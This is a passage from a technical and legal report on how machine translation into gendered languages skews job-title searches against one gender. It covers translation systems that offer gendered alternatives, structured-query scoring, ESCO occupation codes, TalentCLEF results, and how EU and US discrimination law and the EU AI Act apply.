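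To teach a model this format, the researchers needed translations that already contained such pairs. They prepared about 50,000 examples for each of five languages and used them to train software that adds pairs to ordinary translations:

1. A language model labels each person in the English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous.
2. If anyone is ambiguous, a second model rewrites the existing translation twice, once with all the ambiguous people masculine and once with all of them feminine.
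3. The software merges the two versions and puts the words that differ into pairs.
4. Another model links each pair to the right person.

They ran a large collection of translations through these steps and trained the final translator on the result. This translator needs no extra components and takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. The table shows its scores in percent. Precision is the share of the system's output that was correct, and recall is the share of the output it should have produced that it did produce.

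| English into | Offering alternatives: precision | Offering alternatives: recall | Gendered pairs: precision | Gendered pairs: recall | Pairs linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3 | 92.0 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 92.5 |
| Portuguese | 92.2 | 94.4 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 94.2 |
| Italian | 93.7 | 89.4 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 94.6 |
| French | 87.3 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 92.5 |
| German | 86.7 | 87.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 94.2 |
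| Russian | 80.7 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 91.0 |

The system was good at detecting when a sentence needed alternatives. The scores for the pairs themselves are low, but they exclude any correct pairs whose wording differs from the reference translation. When the software added pairs to a translation whose wording was fixed, precision in Spanish was 88% and recall was 93%. General translation quality stayed the same in Spanish and German and fell slightly in the other languages.

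A search by job title rarely needs this, because "nurse" involves one person and two forms. It matters more for systems that translate CVs, which may mention colleagues, managers and patients. Even there, an index of single words doesn't need all 2^k versions, because the all-masculine and all-feminine translations together contain "secretario", "secretaria", "jefe" and "jefa". The mixed versions matter when the system compares whole sentences or shows the translation to a recruiter.

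### Ask a language model for both forms

A language model can follow an instruction to give every alternative, but early results were discouraging. Vanmassenhove asked GPT-3.5 to translate 50 English sentences into Italian. Without other instructions, it gave both genders for three of them. When Vanmassenhove asked for all possible gendered alternatives, 16 of the 50 answers were completely correct. Half of the answers lacked a valid alternative, and all the missing alternatives were feminine.

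Another problem was that 17 of the answers contained wrong translations. When GPT-3.5 translated a sentence about the speaker's mother, some versions changed her to a father, a brother or a sister. It correctly gave both masculine and feminine translations of "psychiatrist", but then added two versions with "ginecologo" (gynaecologist). In a search, an error like the second would bring in people from another profession.

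GPT-4 did much better when it only had to rewrite. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave it English translations of Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian sentences and asked for feminine, masculine and neutral versions. When only pronouns had to change and everyone in the original translation had the same gender, 96% to 99% of the results matched the reference exactly. With gendered nouns such as "sister", the figure was usually between 50% and 80%. Some of the mismatches were acceptable, such as "Ms." instead of "Mrs.", but the most common error in Turkish was to leave a noun unchanged. Job-title searches also depend on gendered nouns, although the nouns in this test were English and many were words for relatives.

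Newer prompts are meant to stop the model from changing anything except gender. *FairQE* (2026), a system for reducing gender bias in automatic scores of translation quality, uses language models to create versions of a translation in different genders. Its instructions include "NO paraphrase and NO sentence restructuring" and allow the model to replace only words that an earlier step identified as gendered. A similar rule for job titles would require the model to keep the occupation the same and return nothing if a gendered form doesn't exist.

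The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores are out of date. Current models are far more capable and can probably supply the masculine and feminine forms of most common job titles, but a published score for this exact task would be better evidence than a general impression. An employer can get reliable forms without relying on either, because recruiters search for the same titles repeatedly. It can generate both forms once for every title in the search log, have a native speaker correct them, and store the list. The live system then needs the translator only for titles not on the list. Stored forms also avoid the random variation that comes from sampling.

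### What the programming interfaces offer in 2026

A search system gets translations through a programming interface, which can behave differently from a translation website.

Microsoft's translation API now lets developers set the gender of a translation. *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) announced in June that this setting had moved from preview to general availability. According to Microsoft's documentation for the preview, *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, each request lists the translations the developer wants, and each translation can have a gender of "female", "male" or "neutral". To get both the feminine and masculine forms in Spanish, the developer asks for Spanish twice in the same request. In Microsoft's example, a sentence about a doctor comes back once with "la médica" and once with "el médico".

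In an example from the same documentation, a single request without the setting translates a sentence beginning "Doctor is available next Monday" into Spanish and German. The doctor is a woman in Spanish ("la médica") and a man in German ("der Arzt"). Microsoft says a neutral source should produce a neutral translation, or a random gender if the language has no neutral term, but a search system shouldn't rely on a random choice.

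Microsoft's gender control works only when a large language model does the translating, not the default standard model. Using a language model requires a separate resource. Each request can contain 50 texts instead of 1,000, and each text can be only a tenth as long. That is plenty for job titles but could be awkward for a database of CVs. Microsoft charges for language models by the token (a word or part of a word), and in its examples, asking for both genders doubles the number of tokens.

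Developers should also check the fallback setting. By default, the preview service may use a general system if the chosen model doesn't support a language pair. Since the standard model has no gender control, the search could return to a single form without anyone noticing. With the fallback turned off, the service produces an error message, which is much easier to spot.

Systems that call Google, DeepL, Amazon or Apple can't use Microsoft's setting, and those providers may not offer an equivalent. Google's paired translations started on its website, and most of Garg's co-authors worked at Apple, but neither a website feature nor a research paper shows what an API returns. A developer can check the current documentation for a gender option or a field for alternatives, then send "nurse" and "engineer" and read the complete response. If it contains only one form, the developer can still use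 the "He is:" and "She is:" templates with any provider.

### Neutral and inclusive forms

A gender-neutral term is a useful addition to the query but a poor replacement for the gendered forms, because most people don't use it. In the earlier example with 200 nurses, an exact search for "profesional de enfermería" would find only the four people who wrote that.

They are also harder to produce reliably. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested five open language models on translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, using 1,500 European Parliament sentences for each language. Half specified a gender, and the other half left it open and needed a neutral translation. The models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it.

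The models were good at labelling, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. But they often labelled a sentence as neutral and then translated it with masculine or feminine words. In many cases, translations labelled neutral matched their label less than half the time. Detailed guidelines helped, especially with larger models, and the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, did best overall. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but these results are a good reason to check the translation rather than rely on the model's label.

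Even perfect neutral translations would be hard to match. The researchers had three professional translators write neutral versions of the same 200 sentences, and all three agreed in only 11% of cases in Spanish and 9% in German. For "pensioners", the Spanish translators wrote the equivalents of "there are pensioners who", "those who receive pensions" and "pensioned people". Job titles can be worded in fewer ways than whole sentences, but a nurse could still write "profesional de enfermería" or "personal de enfermería" (nursing staff). If the machine translator returns only one of these, the search will miss the other.

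The guidelines in that study excluded inclusive forms, both double forms such as "enfermero/a" and new gender-neutral endings, so a model that follows them perfectly will never produce these spellings, which some candidates use. Saunders and colleagues tested whether software could recognise such forms. They added one translation with placeholders for new gender endings to each list of 20 masculine ones, and the software picked it out 92% of the time. But the translator hadn't produced those forms itself, and in most cases it still has to learn them from very few examples.

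Rules are probably more reliable than translation for producing the variants of a job title. Vanmassenhove suggests exploring rules that generate neutral alternatives after translation, since gender agreement is fairly systematic. Once a system has "enfermero" and "enfermera", a short program can add "enfermero/a", "enfermera/o", "enfermer@" and "enfermere". For German, it can add "Ingenieur*in", "Ingenieur:in" and "Ingenieur_in". French forms are less regular, but a developer could check the program's output against *FairTranslate*, which contains masculine, feminine and inclusive translations of sentences about many occupations.

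### What two forms still leave out

A search can miss people of both genders even when the translator returns correct masculine and feminine forms, because many jobs have more than one name. The 2021 list of occupations has four Spanish words for "plumber": "plomero" and "fontanero" for men, "plomera" and "fontanera" for women. People in Spain generally say "fontanero", while "plomero" is common in Latin America. If the translator returns only "plomero" and "plomera", an exact search misses most plumbers in Spain. An audit that compares only men and women would find no gap, because the search misses both equally.

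Synonyms can also exclude one gender more than the other. A translator that returns "Krankenpfleger" and "Krankenschwester" for "nurse" covers both genders, but an index that matches exactly will still miss a woman who uses the more modern "Krankenpflegerin". Some common German stemmers don't connect her title with "Krankenpfleger" either. The stored list of titles therefore needs a column for synonyms as well as one for each gender, and the best place to find synonyms is in candidates' profiles.

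## Make the search match every form, or remove gender before matching

Even when a stored list supplies both "ingeniero" and "ingeniera" for "engineer", a search can push one gender to the top of the results and the other to the bottom, because search formulas usually score each word separately. Developers can prevent this by making the system count all forms of a title as one word, or by removing gender from the query and the profiles before the system compares them.

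### Why two forms can still compete

BM25's extra weight for rare words can distort live searches as well as audits, since the rarer gendered form describes the same job. If n out of N profiles contain a word, its usual rarity weight is:

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose 400 of 10,000 profiles contain "ingeniero" and 50 others contain "ingeniera". The masculine form gets a weight of 3.22 and the feminine form 5.29. If the query is just these two words and the profiles are otherwise alike, all 50 women rank above all 400 men, and a recruiter who reads only the first 50 profiles sees no men.

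The difference can also outweigh the rest of the query. Suppose the recruiter adds "Madrid", which has a weight of 1.61 because 2,000 profiles contain it. A man in Madrid scores 3.22 + 1.61 = 4.83 and still ranks below a woman whose profile doesn't mention Madrid, because she scores 5.29 for her job title alone. Someone who wrote "ingeniero/ingeniera" gets both title weights, 8.51 in total, and ranks above nearly everyone.

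This would boost women in engineering, which some might welcome, but it would put men first in nursing. In both fields, the size of the boost depends on how many people share a spelling, which has nothing to do with their suitability.

Developers of cross-language search had the same problem with ordinary translations. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (Galuščáková, Oard and Nair, 2021) describes early systems that put every possible translation of a word into one long query. The rarest translations dominated the results, and even carefully balancing the weights between query words didn't work particularly well.

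Weighting each form by how likely the translator is to produce it brings back the translator's skew. If the translator gives "ingeniero" a probability of 97% and "ingeniera" 3%, the scores become 0.97 × 3.22 = 3.12 and 0.03 × 5.29 = 0.16. Every man then outranks every woman. Even a woman in Madrid scores 1.77, well below a man who lives elsewhere. Although the query contains both forms, the top of the list looks much as it did when the translator returned only one.

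### Count all the forms as one term

The standard remedy, structured queries, comes from Pirkola's *The Effects of Query Structure and Dictionary Setups* (1998). It treats all translations of a query word as synonyms. For each profile, the system adds up the occurrences of all the forms. It then calculates a single rarity weight from the number of profiles that contain at least one form.

In the example, 450 profiles contain "ingeniero" or "ingeniera", so everyone's title has a weight of 3.10. A profile with both words counts as mentioning the title twice. Each repetition adds less to a BM25 score, so at the usual settings that profile scores about 4.3 instead of 8.51.

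In *Applying query structuring in cross-language retrieval*, Pirkola, Puolamäki and Järvelin (2003) translated English queries into Finnish with an electronic dictionary and searched 55,000 newspaper articles. Structured queries did markedly better than unstructured ones. Finnish rarely marks gender, so the experiment supports the method only as a general way to handle several translations. The method's arithmetic is the basis for concluding that it treats gendered forms equally.

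Developers who use Apache Lucene don't have to program this themselves. Lucene's *Class SynonymQuery* documents a query that scores several words as if the index held them as one. Lucene's source code differs slightly from Pirkola's method because it uses the number of profiles that contain the most common form, instead of the number that contain any form. In the example, this gives a weight of 3.22 instead of 3.10, but the weight is still the same for men and women.

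Lucene also lets developers give each synonym a boost between 0 and 1. According to Apache Lucene's *LUCENE-9823*, the boost multiplies the number of times the word occurs in a document. Using the translator's probabilities as boosts would bring the skew back, so all gendered forms should keep the default boost of 1.

Lucene's synonym query accepts only single words, so "profesional de enfermería" (nursing professional) needs a separate phrase query with its own weight. A post in Elastic's discussion forum, *Weird scoring when using multi word synonyms*, explains that the software approximates a phrase's rarity by adding up the rarity weights of its words. People with gender-neutral titles like this one could therefore rank above or below other candidates just because their title is a phrase.

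A more thorough solution is to merge the forms when building the index. Darwish and Oard's *Probabilistic Structured Query Methods* describes this as the usual approach when developers know in advance which words should match. For example, the software could replace "enfermero", "enfermera", "enfermero/a" and "profesional de enfermería" with one internal token, such as "job_nurse". It has to do this before splitting the text at punctuation, and make the same replacement in queries.

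With a merged index, the translator's choice of gender no longer matters for any title on the list. If the translator returns only "enfermera", the software converts it to "job_nurse" and finds CVs with either the masculine or the feminine form. The same applies to English CVs translated into Spanish. Stemming merges forms automatically, but only those with the same stem. A list has to be maintained by somebody, and the developer has to rebuild at least part of the index after each change.

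### When translation probabilities help

Pirkola's method is vulnerable to wrong translations. Darwish and Oard imagine a query word that translates to a rare word such as "superfluous" 99.9% of the time and to "the" 0.1% of the time. If the system treats both as full synonyms, the query word looks as common as "the" and loses almost all its weight.

Their solution, probabilistic structured queries, multiplies each translation's counts by its probability p before adding them up:

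count in a profile = sum of p × (occurrences of that translation)

number of profiles = sum of p × (profiles containing that translation)

Darwish and Oard tested this with 50 English search topics on 383,872 Arabic news articles. Using only the most probable translation of each word gave a mean average precision of 0.16. Pirkola's method reached 0.19 when they discarded the less probable translations, but fell to 0.01 when they kept every translation. The probabilistic method peaked at 0.20 and still scored 0.19 with every translation included.

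The probabilities are clearly useful for ordinary ambiguity, but they can do harm with gendered forms, because "ingeniera" is a good translation of "engineer" even if the translator rarely produces it. With a probability of 3%, a woman's job title counts as only 0.03 of a mention.

The harm depends on which direction of translation the probabilities describe. Darwish and Oard scaled theirs so that all translations of an English word add up to 100%, which means a higher probability for the masculine form leaves less for the feminine form. Galuščáková and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability that each document word translates into the query word. Both "ingeniero" and "ingeniera" nearly always translate into "engineer", so both can have a probability of, say, 95%.

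The table compares the methods on the same 10,000 profiles, assuming that each engineer's profile is of average length and mentions the title once.

| Method | Score for "ingeniero" | Score for "ingeniera" |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate words | 3.22 | 5.29 |
| Separate words, weighted 97% and 3% | 3.12 | 0.16 |
| Pirkola: one term | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Darwish and Oard: counts weighted 97% and 3% | 3.19 | 0.17 |
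| Reverse probabilities, 95% for both | 3.06 | 3.06 |

Reverse probabilities work only if they are accurate for both forms, and the software has fewer examples to learn from when a form is rare. If it estimated 80% for "ingeniera" instead of 95%, the scores would be 3.08 for men and 2.79 for women. Even this small gap puts every woman below every man if their profiles are otherwise alike.

Discarding unlikely translations is another risk. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoff of Probabilistic Structured Queries for Cross-Language Information Retrieval* (Yang, Mayfield and colleagues, 2024) explains that some pruning is necessary, because otherwise almost every word in the vocabulary could count as a possible translation and the search would be too slow. Darwish and Oard added translations, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passed a threshold. If "ingeniero" has a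 97% probability, any threshold below that would drop "ingeniera" completely.

The safest approach is to merge the gendered forms first, then use probabilities only to choose between different meanings. For the English query "cook", the forms "cocinero" and "cocinera" would share one probability, and the verb "cocinar" would have another.

### Give every form the same occupation code

An occupation code can serve as the internal token, and ESCO already supplies the codes and many of the words. According to ESCO's *Occupations*, the classification has 3,039 occupations, each with one preferred term and a varying number of alternative and hidden terms in 28 languages.

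ESCO also marks whether a term suits a woman, a man or someone of unknown gender. An occupation can have one recommended term for women and one for men, along with other feminine, masculine and neutral terms. In ESCO's German example, the preferred term for a specialist doctor is "Facharzt/in", and the recommended terms are "Fachärztin" for a woman and "Facharzt" for a man. All three belong to the same occupation, so a system that loads every term can match any of them with the others.

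Loading only the preferred terms would miss some of the forms that candidates use. ESCO notes that people may not want a preferred term in their own CVs, since a woman who worked as a waitress would probably rather write "waitress" than "waiter/waitress". The system should also load the hidden terms, which exist for searching, though ESCO doesn't recommend displaying them. ESCO gives the example of the feminine "Priesterin", which could be a hidden term for a Roman Catholic priest.

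ESCO suggests that applications can use the gender marks to filter terms in a search. This makes sense when someone filling in a CV wants a suitable title, but in a recruiter's search it would again exclude candidates by gender.

National lists vary in how they handle gender. A training document from Madrid's regional government labels one nursing code with both "enfermeros" and "enfermeras". The occupation list of SEPE, Spain's public employment service, includes the masculine "Directores financieros" for financial directors. A developer who builds a dictionary from masculine labels has to add the feminine forms.

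The number of occupation names in ESCO also differs between languages. Retyk, Gascó and colleagues (2024) counted 33,813 in English, 16,502 in Spanish and 4,956 in Estonian for *MELO*, a set of tests for matching job titles to ESCO. The counts come from slightly different versions of ESCO, and some of the difference reflects grammar and translation choices, but a title missing from one language can still leave people who use it without a match.

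Job advertisements can help to fill the gaps. The European Commission compared the terms for new occupations with job titles in vacancies and found around 50 more to add (ESCO, 2023). Employers looking for missing gendered forms would do better to compare the list with candidates' own profiles, because vacancies contain the words employers use. ESCO advises implementers against changing the preferred terms and descriptions but allows them to make adaptations for local needs.

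### What happens to titles without a code

Software usually assigns the codes, and some titles end up without one. *STEP* (2026), a study of career paths, shows how this can happen. A commercial classifier read the job title and description from each CV entry, and the system accepted the best ESCO code if the classifier's confidence was above 0.45. Otherwise, the classifier tried again with a standardised title written by a language model, and its confidence had to exceed 0.85. The system labelled the remaining entries "unknown".

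That is sensible for research, where a wrong code can be worse than a missing one. But in a hiring system that filters by code, nobody finds a person coded "unknown", so a small gender difference in confidence could have a large effect. Suppose a classifier gives a man's "ingeniero de caminos" (civil engineer) a confidence of 0.47 and a woman's "ingeniera de caminos" 0.43. He gets a code straight away, while her title has to pass the much stricter second test.

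Such a difference is plausible when software assigns codes by comparing embeddings. One tool in *JobHop* (2025), a dataset of career histories, picks the ESCO codes whose embeddings are closest to that of the job title. García-Sardiña and colleagues found that the masculine and feminine forms of a title can have different embeddings, so the closest code could differ too. A simple check is to run both forms of each title through the classifier and compare their codes.

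Some job titles have no suitable occupation code, whatever the candidate's gender. *Noise is Signal* (2026) reports a June 2026 search for "prompt engineer" in O\*NET, the American occupation database. It returned 20 occupations, including aerospace and civil engineers, but none described the job.

Other job titles have too many occupation codes. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) examined forms that American employers file when they hire foreign workers, and found an average of 20.8 codes per title. If a recruiter picks one code and the software has assigned another to a candidate with the same title, a strict filter removes the candidate.

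A language model may not solve this from memory. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) asked six leading models for the official codes of Chinese job titles, and the models invented or mismatched the codes for 80% to 100% of titles. It is safer to give the model a list of possible codes to choose from.

A hiring system can exclude fewer people if it includes candidates who match on either the job title's code or the text search. Someone whose title has no code can then still be found through the words in their profile. The employer should also count the titles without a code separately for each gendered form.

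### Translate both sides into English

Another approach is to remove gender from the titles altogether. The best-documented example is the system that the Ixa team from the University of the Basque Country entered in TalentCLEF 2025. Rodriguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2025), in *A Two-Stage Multilingual Job Title Matching System*, explain how it worked:

1. The system tidied up the job titles, for example by expanding abbreviations and changing "Engineer Senior" to "Senior Engineer".
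2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the Spanish and German titles into English. "Vicepresidente" and "Vicepresidenta" both became "Vice President".
3. The system used embeddings to find up to 20 ESCO codes for each title, unless it found a perfect match. It then retrieved every title that shared at least one code with the query.
4. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, discarded unrelated titles and ranked the rest.
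5. The system converted the English titles back into the original Spanish or German ones.

The shared English titles help explain the system's perfect RBO of 1.00. Llama's settings allowed some randomness, so two runs would probably have differed a little. The system therefore seems to have ranked each English title once and used the result for both genders.

Translation also improved accuracy. The table gives the MAP for the version that kept ESCO codes whose similarity was close to the best match's.

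| Language | Without translation | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.122 | 0.173 |
| German | 0.110 | 0.169 |
| English | 0.199 | 0.199 |

The improvement may have come from a change of embedding model rather than from removing gender. The team used one model for English and a different, multilingual one for Spanish and German, so translating the titles probably also meant switching to the English model. Rodriguez and colleagues had found in earlier tests that their system worked better in English.

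The results were still poor. In Spanish, the winning team, AlexU-NLP, had a MAP of 0.527, about three times as high as Ixa's. But translation can't be the main reason, because Ixa scored only 0.199 on titles that were originally in English. The ESCO codes are a more likely cause. For "reliability engineer", the system retrieved "junior engineer", "computational engineering student" and "technical writer", which all shared the same broad code. A better matching method might keep the perfect stability without losing so much accuracy.

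Converting the titles back into Spanish and German made the lists longer, because one English title could correspond to several originals. For example, "Business Development Vice President" became both "Vicepresidente de desarrollo de negocios" and "Vicepresidenta de desarrollo de negocios". When a list was too long, the team arbitrarily kept only the first 80 entries.

The effect of such a cut depends on the order of the entries. Suppose the system ranks 60 English titles, each with a masculine and a feminine Spanish form, for a total of 120 entries. If the two forms of each title stay together, a cut to the first 80 entries keeps 40 jobs in both genders. If the software adds all the masculine forms first, the same cut keeps 60 masculine titles and only 20 feminine ones. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report which forms their cut removed. RBO couldn't have revealed a problem, since both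 queries would have received the same shortened list.

The cut could also lower accuracy. According to Gasco and colleagues, the test queries averaged 57.9 relevant titles in Spanish and 65.1 in German. Eighty places can hold all the relevant titles for an average query only if few of the entries are wrong. A better design would make the cut while the titles are still in English and then restore every gendered form of the titles that remain.

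Translating job titles into English doesn't always remove gender. "Camarero" and "camarera" may become "waiter" and "waitress", and English also has "steward" and "stewardess". A short list that merges such pairs would help. Developers also need to prevent translations that add gender, such as "male nurse" for "enfermero".

A system can also make CVs searchable in English without fully translating them. It can apply probabilistic structured queries to the documents, so that "enfermero" and "enfermera" both add to the count for "nurse". *HLTCOE at TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) cites earlier work which found that doing this during indexing gives the best results and keeps searches fast. Galuščáková and colleagues note that the index grows with the number of translations stored for each word. That growth matters little for gendered job titles, since several Spanish forms translate to the same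 English word.

### Compare meanings or skills instead of titles

Multilingual embeddings let a system compare an English query with Spanish profiles without translating either. According to Goworek and colleagues, they have become the dominant method in cross-language search. The system doesn't have to choose a gender for the query, but Jouanneau and colleagues found that profiles that differ only in gender can still rank differently.

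One simple adjustment is to search with both gendered forms and average the scores. Suppose "ingeniero" has a similarity of 0.90 with a man's profile and 0.84 with a woman's, and "ingeniera" has the reverse. The average is 0.87 for both. But if the model also adds 0.03 to every masculine profile, the man's average rises to 0.90 while the woman's stays at 0.87. Averaging therefore removes the effect of a gender mismatch between query and profile, but it can't correct a model that scores one gender higher whatever the query. The developer would have to test which of these problems the model has.

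A system can also extract skills and tasks from each profile and compare those, since Spanish skill descriptions often don't mark gender. The nursing document from the Comunidad de Madrid lists skills such as "recetar medicamentos" (prescribe medication) and "proporcionar cuidados paliativos" (provide palliative care), which are worded the same for a man and a woman.

The winner of TalentCLEF 2026, classum, used skill and task profiles of this kind. It had the highest accuracy in the competition, with a MAP of 0.704 for English vacancies and Spanish CVs, and an average RBO of 0.99 when the gender of the CVs changed. So a system can be both stable and accurate, although Ixa's results might suggest otherwise. Gasco and colleagues think extracting skills and tasks probably reduced the influence of names and gendered titles. But classum also combined several embedding models and used language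 models to score the candidates, which could also have made the rankings more stable.

QTPride's results suggest that extracting skills isn't enough by itself. The team converted vacancies and CVs into structured records and used ESCO's network of skills. It came second in accuracy, but its average RBO was only 0.88, and 0.86 for English vacancies and Spanish CVs. QTPride also compared the full text of the CVs, so names and gendered titles could still affect the ranking. To prevent this, a system has to extract skills and also stop using the original text for ranking.

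A search based entirely on extracted skills could miss people of any gender who write only a job title and an employer, because that leaves little to extract. The extraction can also carry gender over, for example if it copies "enfermera titulada" (qualified nurse) into a list of qualifications. The developer can check for this by extracting skills from a masculine and a feminine version of the same CV and comparing the results.

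### Why re-ranking comes too late

Some systems balance the results by gender after the search. This can help people who rank too low, but not people the search missed.

In the earlier example with 200 nurses, an exact search for "enfermera" finds no men, so a re-ranker can't meet a target of giving men a fifth of the first 20 places, or four places. LinkedIn's published method wouldn't detect the problem, because its target is the gender balance of the retrieved profiles. A target based on the whole database would at least reveal that men are missing, and the software could alert someone when it can't meet the target.

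Retrieving more candidates in the first pass helps if the system compares embeddings, because a man ranked 150th may then reach the re-ranker. It doesn't help with exact matching, where the men have no score.

Developers can make this worse without noticing if they judge the first pass by accuracy alone. When Rodriguez and colleagues selected ESCO codes more strictly in a preliminary test on English titles, MAP rose from 0.163 to 0.210, but recall fell from 82% to 61%, so the stricter version missed many more relevant titles. They stress that this first step needs high recall. An employer should therefore set a minimum recall for each gendered form before trying to improve the ranking.

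### Which repair suits which system

The right fix depends mainly on where the translation happens. Any fix needs a new audit afterwards, because a job title missing from a list or a change of embedding model can bring the problem back.

| Where gender enters | Suitable repair | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system translates the query into a gendered language | Search for all forms as one term | Someone has to maintain the list of forms; phrases need separate treatment |
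| The system translates profiles into a gendered language | Merge all forms into one token in the index and in queries | The index needs rebuilding when the list changes |
| The system translates queries and profiles into English | Merge pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress"; shorten lists before restoring the original titles | Translating the whole collection; translation errors |
| Software assigns occupation codes | Attach every form to its code and keep a text search for people without one | Checking codes and adding missing titles in each language |
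| The system compares embeddings without translating | Average the scores for both forms and test for a remaining preference | Extra computing; a general preference for one gender remains |
| A language model rewrites profiles before ranking | Extract skills and tasks without gendered wording, and rank on those | A model has to process every profile; short profiles may have too few skills |
| The search finds everyone but ranks one form lower | Retrieve more candidates, then re-rank | Slower searches; no help for people the search didn't retrieve |

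## Check the system against discrimination and AI law

An employer can break discrimination law without meaning to treat anyone differently. The EU's Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, prohibits indirect discrimination, which is an apparently neutral practice that puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage and that the employer can't objectively justify. The American equivalent is disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

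No court or regulator seems to have published a ruling on candidates left out of search results because software translated a search term into one gendered form. Applying either test to such a search is therefore an inference from general rules.

### How the tests apply to a search for "nurse"

In the earlier example, the system translates "nurse" as "enfermera", so exact matching finds all 150 people with that title and none of the 40 who wrote "enfermero". Suppose the 150 are all women and the 40 are all men.

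In the EU, a court would first have to decide whether the law protects men who never applied for the job. Directive 2006/54/EC covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice found that employers' statements about prospective employees were discriminatory, even though no formal recruitment procedure was under way. Searching a database is closer to hiring than making a public statement, so the law probably covers it.

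One of the men would then need facts that suggest a disadvantage. Zero out of 40 against 150 out of 150 would be strong evidence, but he is unlikely to have those numbers. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that claimants don't have to produce specific statistics that they can't easily get. In *Meister* (2012), it ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's recruitment file, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Once discrimination is presumed, the employer has to disprove it.

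To justify the practice, the employer needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Searching Spanish profiles in English is a legitimate aim, but leaving out 40 suitable nurses doesn't serve it. Because the employer could have searched for both forms at little cost, it would be very hard to argue that searching for only one was necessary. The employer would do better to dispute that the search disadvantaged men, for example by showing that recruiters also found them through other searches.

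A claimant might argue that this is direct discrimination, which EU law almost never allows an employer to justify. The Court of Justice treats using a criterion as direct discrimination if the criterion is inseparable from sex, as pregnancy is. The argument is plausible for nurses, because hardly any man calls himself an "enfermera", but weaker for engineers, because some women call themselves "ingeniero".

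The American test has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The men's rate here is zero.
2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The grammatical gender of a job title has nothing to do with nursing.
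3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt. Searching for every form would be a good candidate.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't excuse a discriminatory test by promoting enough people from the affected group later in the process. By the same reasoning, an employer couldn't excuse a search that excludes men by hiring enough men through other channels to balance its workforce.

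American law may give less protection to people who never applied. The disparate-impact rule in Title VII protects employees and applicants, and a man whose profile is only in a database may be neither. An executive order of April 2025 also weakened federal enforcement by telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though it left Title VII unchanged and individuals can still sue.

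### Whether the EU AI Act covers the translator

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems, which include those intended for recruiting or selecting people. In draft guidelines published for consultation in May 2026, the European Commission gives two examples close to the nurse search. It classifies a tool that searches job boards and CV databases for matching profiles and produces a shortlist as high-risk, but exempts a tool that only organises incoming CVs into a database for recruiters to search.

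Many search products do something in between, but ranking usually makes them high-risk. One ground for exemption is that a system performs only a "narrow procedural task", and under the draft, a system that scores or ranks its input does more than that. A system that profiles people can't be exempt, and profiling includes using someone's data to predict how well they would do a job. A vendor also can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a recruiter make the final choice.

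Preparatory tasks are another ground for exemption, and Recital 53 of the AI Act gives the "translation of initial documents" as an example. A vendor might therefore argue that the translator is exempt even if the rest of the product isn't. But the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so a component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed those outputs.

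A translated query helps determine who can appear on the shortlist, so a translator inside a sourcing or ranking tool is very probably covered, although the Commission's recruitment examples don't mention translation. The case for exemption is stronger for a translator that only helps the recruiter read profiles after the search.

Some versions of the fault fall outside these rules because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The Danish employer in the earlier example used a public translation website, which doesn't become a recruitment system when someone pastes its output into a CV search. The Commission's draft also excludes tools that jobseekers use on their own behalf to find vacancies. Discrimination law still applies to the Danish employer, whichever translator it used.

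### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, still gave the December 2027 date. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

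Many existing products may remain exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Adding a second gendered form to each query seems like a minor change, and replacing a word index with a language model that ranks candidates is probably a significant one, but this is a guess about how regulators will interpret "significant".

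Once the duties apply, the vendor must manage the system's risks, examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how it works, make it keep logs, and tell employers about its limitations. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Several of these duties are relevant to grammatical gender, though none mentions it. A vendor must examine its test data for bias, which it can hardly do if every Spanish job title in the data is masculine. The Act also requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and a recruiter who sees only "nurse" on the screen can't oversee the system's choice of "enfermera".

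The 2026 regulation also widened the permission to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. An audit of job titles will seldom need this permission, because sex isn't one of the special categories in EU data protection law and the permission applies only where other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. Artificial profiles like those in the earlier audit are usually enough. Ordinary data protection rules still apply to real CVs.

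### Gender-neutral job titles

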